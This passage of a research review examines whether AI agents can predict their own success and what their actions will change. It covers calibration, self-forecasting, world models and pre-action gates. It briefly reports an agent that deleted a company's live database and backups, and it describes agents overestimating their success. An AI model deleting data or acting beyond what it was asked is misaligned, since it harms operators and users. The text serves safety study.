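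Progress in AI itself may be such an area. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. He counts this as a miss. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so the single case proves little, but he describes forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by luck, though they may share one cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors.

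### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment is closer to what an agent needs to predict, because someone deliberately changes one thing and measures the effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated method on 276 economics field experiments, in which researchers had tried a change on people in everyday settings. The method predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly but did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

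That figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new experiments. The experiments came from well-known published work, so the model may have read about the results. Published experiments may also tend to find the effect their designers expected, in which case always predicting the expected effect would score well. The 78% accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't show whether the method was less confident about the 22% it got wrong.

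The strongest claim for social science is the title of a 2026 *Nature* article by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments", cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Some researchers instead have a model answer as the participants and check whether its answers resemble real data. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) rejects that check. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 43% do after reading a message. A simulation with 41.5% support in both groups is within 1.5 points of each real figure, yet it predicts that the message has no effect. Similarly, a model of a server could closely reproduce ordinary logs and still fail to predict what a particular command would change.

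*SciPredict* (2026) tested models' predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, with web search turned off, and compared them with human experts' predictions. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The paper calls this strong calibration, but separating predictable cases from unpredictable ones shows discrimination in the sense used here. The paper also reports severe calibration failures in the models.

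The experts' ratings would be useful to a gate even though the experts could not predict many of the results. The gate could accept their predictions on questions rated 5, the top rating, and run a small trial for the rest. One in five expert predictions on the top-rated questions was still wrong. The models' estimates would not help the gate decide which predictions to accept.

In the biology benchmark in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model states the probability that an experiment whose result has not yet been observed will support a hypothesis. RLCR uses scoring rules to train a model's confidence in its answers, and the paper extends this kind of training to forecasts of experiments. It also warns about using a model's beliefs to choose the next experiment. The model would need to revise its probabilities coherently as evidence arrives,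 but other studies have found that language models give too much weight to the information they see first.

### From forecasting events to forecasting one's own actions

Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the four commercial models in the tests by Liptay and colleagues, also powered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Being good at forecasting strikes and court rulings evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will foresee what a command will do. A forecasting agent receives a written question, a list of possible answers and several minutes for research. The PocketOS agent would have had to recognize on its own that it should predict the command's effects, and to think of the possibility that the backups would be deleted too.

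Tournament questions also tend to have informative base rates. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to "no", and the standard Metaculus prompt includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. That is sensible for a forecaster who only observes events, but an agent that deletes a volume is changing the status quo. Among the Opus agent's worst forecasts, human experts found some that relied on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, and an agent's own action can cause that kind of disruption.

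A forecast can go wrong in a subtler way when the question is "if X happens, will Y follow?" Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so the answer could be "yes" even if their victory does no economic harm. The deletion logs described earlier, from engineers who had checked first, mislead in the same way. If z is whether a volume also serves the live system, the ordinary conditional forecast and the causal one are

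P(loss | delete) = Σ_z P(loss | delete, z) · P(z | delete)

P(loss | do(delete)) = Σ_z P(loss | delete, z) · P(z)

where do(delete) means that the agent deletes the volume without any check. Suppose 30% of volumes are shared, deleting a shared one always loses live data, and deleting any other never does. Among the volumes the engineers delete, perhaps only 2% are shared. The conditional forecast is then 2% and perfectly calibrated on the company's records, while the risk for an agent that picks a volume without checking is 30%.

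Alexander describes a remedy similar to the second formula: the forecaster lists the possible common causes and makes a separate forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for a model. The method works only if the list includes the causes that matter. At least one company does something like this, but he knows of no study of how well it works. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

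An agent's forecasts also affect which outcomes are observed. In a tournament, the organisers choose the questions without regard to a bot's answers, and nearly every question resolves. But if a gate stops every action with an estimated risk above 20%, those actions have no outcomes, so nobody can use its records to check whether the higher estimates were right. Among the actions that go ahead, a planner will have favoured those whose risk it underestimated, for the same reason that the best-looking of 100 plans tends to turn out worse than expected. A forecaster that is calibrated in a tournament could therefore be overconfident about the actions an agent selects with its help.

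Some forecasting habits may carry over to agents more easily than the scores do. FutureSearch's system discussed how its forecast might be wrong much more than the commercial models did. This was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its written explanations, compared with 10% for Opus 4.6. An agent could also consider how its prediction might be wrong before deleting something, and this would add only modest time and expense if limited to consequential commands. The Opus forecasts cost $0.55 each and took five or six minutes, which would be too slow for every command in a long session.

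The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to measure causal forecasts directly. Researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed, much as Prasad replayed Atari games, and check a model's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts in the same world. The game is simpler than real politics or a company's servers, but researchers can see what would have followed a different decision, which records of public events don't show.

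## Testing whether agents can predict their own success

As soon as an agent stops, a benchmark can check whether the agent finished its task, so predictions of success are much easier to score than causal forecasts about the wider world. A gate could use these predictions to refer doubtful tasks to a person before the agent starts, stop a run that is going badly, or choose which finished work to review.

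### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changing, on average, about 107 lines across four files. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would solve the task. The second agent could read files and version history but could not run code. Before the work, it saw only the task and the repository. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

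| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ordinary reviews of finished patches had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Always predicting each model's actual success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

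The models were weak at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail, and 100 tasks are too few to measure this ability precisely. For Claude, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work, although they had more information afterwards, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

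Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the actual success rates but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For a patch that added one missing field to a search, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field again and estimated 25% for the patch, which failed.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and the shared prediction was right only 13% of the time. Having a different model review the patch did not reliably help either. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

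### Why rescaling fixed only the calibration

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates by 11 percentage points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. This moves the average toward the actual rate without separating good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling can do the same without a second review. It replaces each estimate q with

q′ = σ(a · ln(q / (1 − q)) + b)

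where σ turns any number into a probability, and an engineer chooses a and b to fit tasks with known outcomes. Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt only reached 0.30.

Suppose that patches estimated at 80% work 37% of the time, and those estimated at 60% work 32% of the time. Setting a to 0.23 and b to −0.85 corrects the estimates to 37% and 32%. But the formula keeps the estimates in the same order whenever a is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The rescaled reviewer is close to predictor A, which gave every command the base rate, and a gate based on it still can't pick out the patches that work.

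The figure of 0.01 probably also makes the method look better than it is. Even a forecaster who always predicted the true long-run rate of 35% would typically miss the observed rate on 100 new tasks by about 4 percentage points.

For the other two models, the bug-hunting prompt may have added information that rescaling can't supply. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. With so few tasks, these differences could also be due to chance.

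### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models use estimates of their own success when mistakes cost money. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict, without reasoning first, whether they would succeed on each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models were less overconfident only among the Claude models.

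The researchers then offered each model 512 different series of nine contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the researchers showed the model the result before the next offer. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn $0 on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

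GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by accepting fewer contracts, not by better recognising which tasks it could solve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. After nine contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%.

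If p is the chance of success, a contract's expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so anyone who cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 50%. For each model and each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

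The thresholds also showed that the models were averse to risk. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far is indifferent between accepting and declining at a 60% chance of success. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

0.6 · u(1) + 0.4 · u(−1) = u(0)

Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one.

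The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, but the estimates were too high. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success on tasks it solves 40% of the time, its expected profit works out to $0.60 per contract, so it accepts and loses $0.20 on average. Correcting the estimate would remove the cause of such losses, while making the model more cautious would only reduce them.

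This evidence supports consistency more than full rationality. Barkan and colleagues also checked that each model's u rises with wealth, but the check could not have failed because their equation produces a rising u for any threshold between 0% and 100%. A model that accepted every contract would also fit a threshold perfectly. Each model wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to match.

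### Confidence as the work proceeds

In a longer experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call, up to a limit of 70. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, as their confidence grew quickly on the problems they went on to solve, and then fell below its starting value as their confidence grew on the others too. The models that reasoned before acting (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did no better than the rest.

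The separate reviewing agents in the SWE-bench Pro experiment showed the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three-quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so using a second agent to make the estimates may not explain the different trends.

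An agent's confidence can predict its success much better once the work is over. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 on hard research questions, most of which required long web searches. Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Stated confidence at that point averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

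The researchers attribute the weak early signal to agents changing their search strategy during a run. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and confidence in a strategy that the agent later drops predicts little about the final answer. Changing strategy is harder on command-line tasks because commands have lasting effects. On these tasks, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, the two Qwen models and GLM-4.7.

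Li and colleagues recommend restarting a research task when the final confidence is low. This works because a failed web search leaves nothing to undo, but a check that blocks bad deletions has to flag the risk before the command runs.

### Tests of newer models

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 100 tasks in simulated homes: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Pro. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several parts. Without giving an error message, the simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop an object. Each model listed the requirements it expected to complete and gave the probability that its list was exactly right.

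All eight models were generally overconfident. Before they started the tasks, the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, well above the 0.53 to 0.64 in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. This difference doesn't establish that newer models are better at predicting their own success, because a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks is easier to rank. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. They kept the same forecast in 87.5% of consecutive reports, and 91% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. When a model mistook an action with no effect for progress, its confidence in an unchanged forecast tended to rise.

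Yang and colleagues also rescaled the confidence scores, fitting and testing on separate tasks, which lowered every model's ECE. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements of what its last action had changed, the ECE fell to 0.0003, but the AUROC was only 0.53 and the rescaled scores were all nearly the same.

Two other studies from October 2026 also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* asked models to predict their chance of success on two sets of command-line tasks before attempting them. GLM-5.2's predictions were 13 and 15 percentage points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 and 41 points too high. The models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* had agents predict their own scores and found that reasoning barely changed the error, while giving the agents more information reduced it.

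### From single steps to a whole task

An agent could instead estimate the chance of success for each step and multiply the results. As with the ten-step plan earlier, the true figure depends on how the failures overlap. If a task needs 50 steps to succeed and each has a calibrated 99% chance, the overall chance can lie anywhere in the range

1 − 50 · 0.01 = 0.50 ≤ P(all 50 steps succeed) ≤ 0.99

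If each step of a 50-step plan succeeds in 99% of runs, the whole plan's success rate depends on how much the failures overlap. It is 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) if the steps are independent, and 50% if each step fails in a different 1%. A gate that checks each step separately could therefore approve a plan that fails half the time.

The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

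P(all steps succeed) = (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λ_T)

where λ_t is the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. Lin and colleagues measured the difference for Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no errors, but the real figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the real figure 27%.

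Multiplying a model's stated confidences can overestimate the chance that every step succeeds. If a model states 95% confidence for steps that succeed 80% of the time, the predicted chance of completing four independent steps is 81%, but the actual chance is 41%. When Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four questions, its expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

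To avoid multiplying, Lin and colleagues ask at several checkpoints during a run for the chance that the whole task will succeed. They compare each estimate with the final outcome and compute a single ECE over all the checkpoints, called the trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE).

Errors at different stages can cancel in this average. Suppose an agent always states a 60% chance of success. Of 100 runs, 70 succeed, but of the 50 that reach step 10, only 20 succeed. The estimate is 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10. If these two steps are the only checkpoints, 90 of the 150 estimates come from runs that succeed. That is 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the stated chance minus the actual success rate at each stage. HotpotQA, in the table, is a set of questions that require facts from several articles.

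| Model and task | TC-ECE | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were badly overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Long runs are often the ones going badly, and the models did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this.

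In ALFWorld, a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. The models' stated chances of success scored 0.53 and 0.29, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the number of steps didn't help predict which of Gemini's runs would succeed, and Gemini's stated chances did better. An engineer therefore has to compare a model's stated confidence with a step counter on the same task before relying on that confidence.

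The errors also came early. In ALFWorld runs with an error, Qwen's first error came about a third of the way through on average, and Llama's about a fifth. Both models gave the first wrong action a confidence of around 85%. About one in ten of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and fewer than one in ten of Llama's.

### Training a calibrator on past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate an agent's chance of success from the token probabilities of its whole run, not from what the agent says about its chances. They summarise these probabilities in 48 features, such as how much confidence varies within a step, how it changes between steps, and how it looks at the first and last steps. A small classifier, much like the probes described earlier, is trained on runs with known outcomes to turn the features into a probability of success. One version drops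 most of the features to avoid fitting noise. On short factual questions, the method improved calibration for agents running on all six models tested: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller version had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the gain on this set came from learning how often the agent fails.

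The benefit on new tasks depended on how closely those tasks resembled the training tasks. The table compares the smaller version's results when trained on another task with its results when trained on the task itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the task | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
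| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

In the fourth row, the transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as one trained on the task, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of reasoning. A large difference in success rates between the two benchmarks could also cause this error, because the classifier's constant depends on how often the agent succeeded in the training data. Either way, an engineer would need outcomes from the new task to discover the error.

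The last row is the most encouraging. The calibrator had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools, even though it was trained only on seven other benchmarks. But the calibrator scores a run only after the run has finished, and its AUROC of 0.65 means that many failed runs get scores similar to those of successful ones.

A second approach trains the agent itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* gives Qwen2.5-7B a Brier-type reward at every step, which scores its stated chance of success against the outcome of the whole episode. In ALFWorld, this training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, which a gate needs to do when choosing between two commands for the same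 task.

### Why success is only a partial stand-in for consequences

All these tests define success by the task's own requirements. The chance of harm depends on more:

P(harm) = P(harm | success) · P(success) + P(harm | failure) · P(failure)

Suppose that in the earlier credential example, deleting the volume clears the error 95% of the time, and 30% of such volumes hold live data. The chance of harm is 30% whether or not the error clears. Suppose also that a second agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug in an isolated copy of a program, where a bad patch harms nobody. A gate that requires an 80% chance of success would approve the deletion and block the patch.

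In the simulated homes, the record of success covers only changes relevant to the task. After picking up a mop and then dropping it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. The benchmark counted this as an error because the task required the mop. If the agent had knocked over a lamp that wasn't part of the task, the correct answer would have been "no change".

An estimate of success is more useful when most of the harm comes from failed attempts. A database migration might corrupt records if it stops halfway and do no damage if it finishes, so a low chance of success would be a warning of harm. But the same chance of failure can call for different responses, depending on whether the mistake can be undone. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be.

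## Testing whether agents can predict what an action will change

A single action is hard to score as right or wrong, because several actions may be right at the same step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore scores confidence only against the final outcome. But an action has a definite effect, which a tester can compare with the agent's prediction.

### Language models as world models

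A language model can make such predictions by standing in for the environment. It receives a description of the system c, the past observations o and actions a, and a proposed action a_t, and writes the observation it expects next:

ô_{t+1} = f(c, o₀, a₀, …, o_t, a_t)

In a terminal, the observation is the text a command prints. On a website it can be a text listing of the page's elements, and in a text game it is the sentence that describes what happened. PETS gives a distribution over next states, but a language world model usually generates a single prediction as text. An engineer who wants probabilities has to sample many predictions or prompt the model to state its confidence.

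*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, trained two such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. In the last stage of training, most of the reward came from another model that compared each prediction with the real observation. On a benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores average grades for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, so they are not the percentage of predictions that were right. Factuality received the lowest grade of the five.

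A second experiment is closer to what a gate needs. The Qwen team trained an agent to predict observations and then gave it command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Whenever the agent's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, the team compared it with what happened next. Training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the agent predicted that a routing setting would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing setting. The agent added the address to the list of valid recipients instead, and the task succeeded.

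The two percentages cover only the steps where the agent chose to predict. Training may have changed which steps those were, so some of the rise could come from predicting easier commands. The percentages also don't show whether the agent was less sure of the predictions that turned out wrong.

### Two predictors that are right equally often

Suppose predictors D and E name the most likely result for each of 100 commands, and each predictor gets 78 right. D assigns 78% confidence to every prediction. E assigns 95% to 80 predictions, 76 of which are right, and 10% to the other 20, 2 of which are right. (The most likely result can have a probability of only 10% when many results are possible.) Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. An engineer has time to check 20 of the commands before they run.

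| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong predictions left after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 78% | 0.17 | 0.5 | 17.6 on average |
| E | 78% | 0.06 | 0.90 | 4 |

With E, the engineer checks the 20 doubtful commands and finds 18 of the 22 errors. With D, the engineer can only check commands picked at random. A predictor with 78.3% accuracy could be like either one. Accuracy also counts a wrong guess about a line of output the same as a wrong guess about a customer database.

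### What the screen shows and what has changed

A command that deletes a file often prints nothing, so a world model that predicts an empty line is right about the next observation even if it doesn't represent the file as deleted. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that the loss may only become visible many steps later, when someone tries to read the file and gets an error.

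The choice of training data can widen this gap. The Qwen team filtered its phone, web and desktop recordings to remove steps that showed no effective change, usually because the system was slow to respond. Keeping these steps would have taught the model to copy the old screen whatever the action. But the filter would also discard steps where the action changed something that the recording did not capture.

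Long and colleagues measured the effect of undetected errors in a simulated environment. An agent attempted ALFWorld's household tasks both in the real game and in a simulation run by a prompted language model. The researchers then replayed the simulated actions in the real game. The agent succeeded at 93% of the tasks in the real game and 97% in the simulation, but only 3% of the simulated solutions worked when replayed. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The language model described the placement as successful, and its later descriptions stayed consistent with that mistake.

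The paper's own system, Trace2Env, keeps a separate record of the state. For each action, it proposes an observation and a list of lasting changes, and a program checks the changes against known rules before saving them. The system treats a missing entry as unknown, so it doesn't assume a file is absent because nobody has mentioned it. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded at 88% of the simulated tasks, and 85% of the tasks succeeded on replay. In a second game, about laboratory science, the success rate on replay rose from 45% to 60%.

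Trace2Env learned from recordings of 40 successful runs of the household game, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that these recordings limit what the simulation can get right. An agent in a system nobody has recorded could not learn this way.

### Whether learning to predict helps agents act

After the Qwen team trained its agent to predict observations, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also rose, from 33% to 40%. The team attributes the gain to better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training agents on wrong answers.

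The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first received a reward for predictions that resembled the true next observation. The second received a reward for predictions that resembled a real observation from a different step, and a coin flip decided the reward for the third. The table gives results for ALFWorld when the agent received a list of allowed actions. The researchers measured prediction accuracy on 1,200 steps that were not in the training data.

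| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Observation from another step | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The agent trained on wrong observations predicted far worse than the untrained agent but was still three times as likely to succeed. All three trained agents considered more alternatives before acting and repeated themselves in far fewer steps, which probably explains much of the gain. Training on correct observations gave a small advantage in a single attempt. That advantage reversed when the agents had to write their actions without a list to choose from. They then succeeded 9% of the time after training on correct observations, 15% after wrong ones and 14% after coin flips.

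Che and colleagues used a much smaller model and different tasks, so their result doesn't refute the Qwen team's explanation, but it does make a rise in task success weak evidence of better foresight. A gate would rely on an agent's predictions whether or not they help the agent finish its tasks, so those predictions have to be tested directly rather than inferred from its success rate.

### Checking the environment before acting

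An agent that can't predict an effect from what it knows may be able to look up the missing fact. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied agents that keep a list of beliefs about their environment, such as whether a tool is available or a door is open. At each step the agent can act or spend the step checking one belief. Their method, EnvProbe, gives belief i the priority

ρ_i = c_i + d_i + s_i + u_i

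where c is the belief's importance to the task, d is its relevance to the planned action, s is the estimated time since the last check, and u is the agent's stated uncertainty. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority if that priority exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left. At PocketOS, "only staging uses this volume" would have scored high on relevance to the deletion, however sure the agent was of it.

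Relying on u alone has a simple limit. An agent that checks only beliefs it is unsure about can find at most a share

1 − (confident wrong beliefs) / (all wrong beliefs)

of its errors. If ten beliefs are wrong and the agent is confident about seven of them, it will find three at best.

Song and Cai tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, in three artificial environments. In one involving chains of tools, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when it used EnvProbe, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals. Dropping the stated uncertainty from the formula raised the share of correct beliefs to 49%, but cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Checks use up steps that the agent needs for the task, so an agent with more accurate beliefs may complete fewer tasks.

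The evidence for the method itself is weak. In the two environments about places and objects, agents that never checked their beliefs ended with 39% of them correct, compared with 34% for EnvProbe, although these figures may come from different sets of runs. In the tool environment, where EnvProbe improved accuracy most, the scoring program recorded none of its checks as correcting a wrong belief. Song and Cai blame the program's limitations.

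A check also shows only the current state. Learning that a volume is shared prevents the accident only if the agent knows how deletion affects a shared volume and its backups.

### When a correct belief does not guide the action

Even an agent that knows the relevant fact may act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate the cost of acting against one's beliefs from the cost of not knowing. Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance that a volume is shared. Deleting the volume is worth +1 if it is not shared and −10 if it is, while asking a person is worth 0. The expected value of deletion is

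0.3 · 1 − 0.7 · 10 = −6.7

If the agent deletes the volume anyway, it does 6.7 worse than if it had asked, which is the best action given its belief. This difference is the belief-action gap. An agent that knew whether the volume was shared would delete it when it was not and ask otherwise, for an average of 0.3. That is also its advantage over always asking, which is the value of perfect information. The total shortfall is 7.0, nearly all of it from ignoring the belief.

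Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a 9-by-9 grid, where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its activations and its values from its choices. The average belief-action gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.21 to 0.31. So reasoning brought actions closer to the estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more certain. The estimates are rough, since the fitted values predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning, with four possible actions.

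The researchers also asked the model directly what each move would do, for example whether it would hit a wall. In three cases the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. The model gave its reports and chose its moves in separate runs, so it may not have used the same information for both.

In a further test, the researchers added one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when its preference for the first was below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases when the preference was 95% or more. One misleading sentence can therefore lead an agent to the wrong action even when its written reasoning contains an accurate warning. A gate that uses the prediction directly does not depend on the agent to follow that prediction.

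### Environments built to be new

Terminals and household games resemble much of what language models have read. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead consists of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo command, and can click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

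*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep each game new. They excluded text, numbers and familiar symbols. They also rejected pairs of games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They took this care because a puzzle that a model has never seen can still be of a familiar kind. While solving puzzles from an earlier ARC benchmark, for example, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt never gave it. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that similar puzzles were well represented in the model's training.

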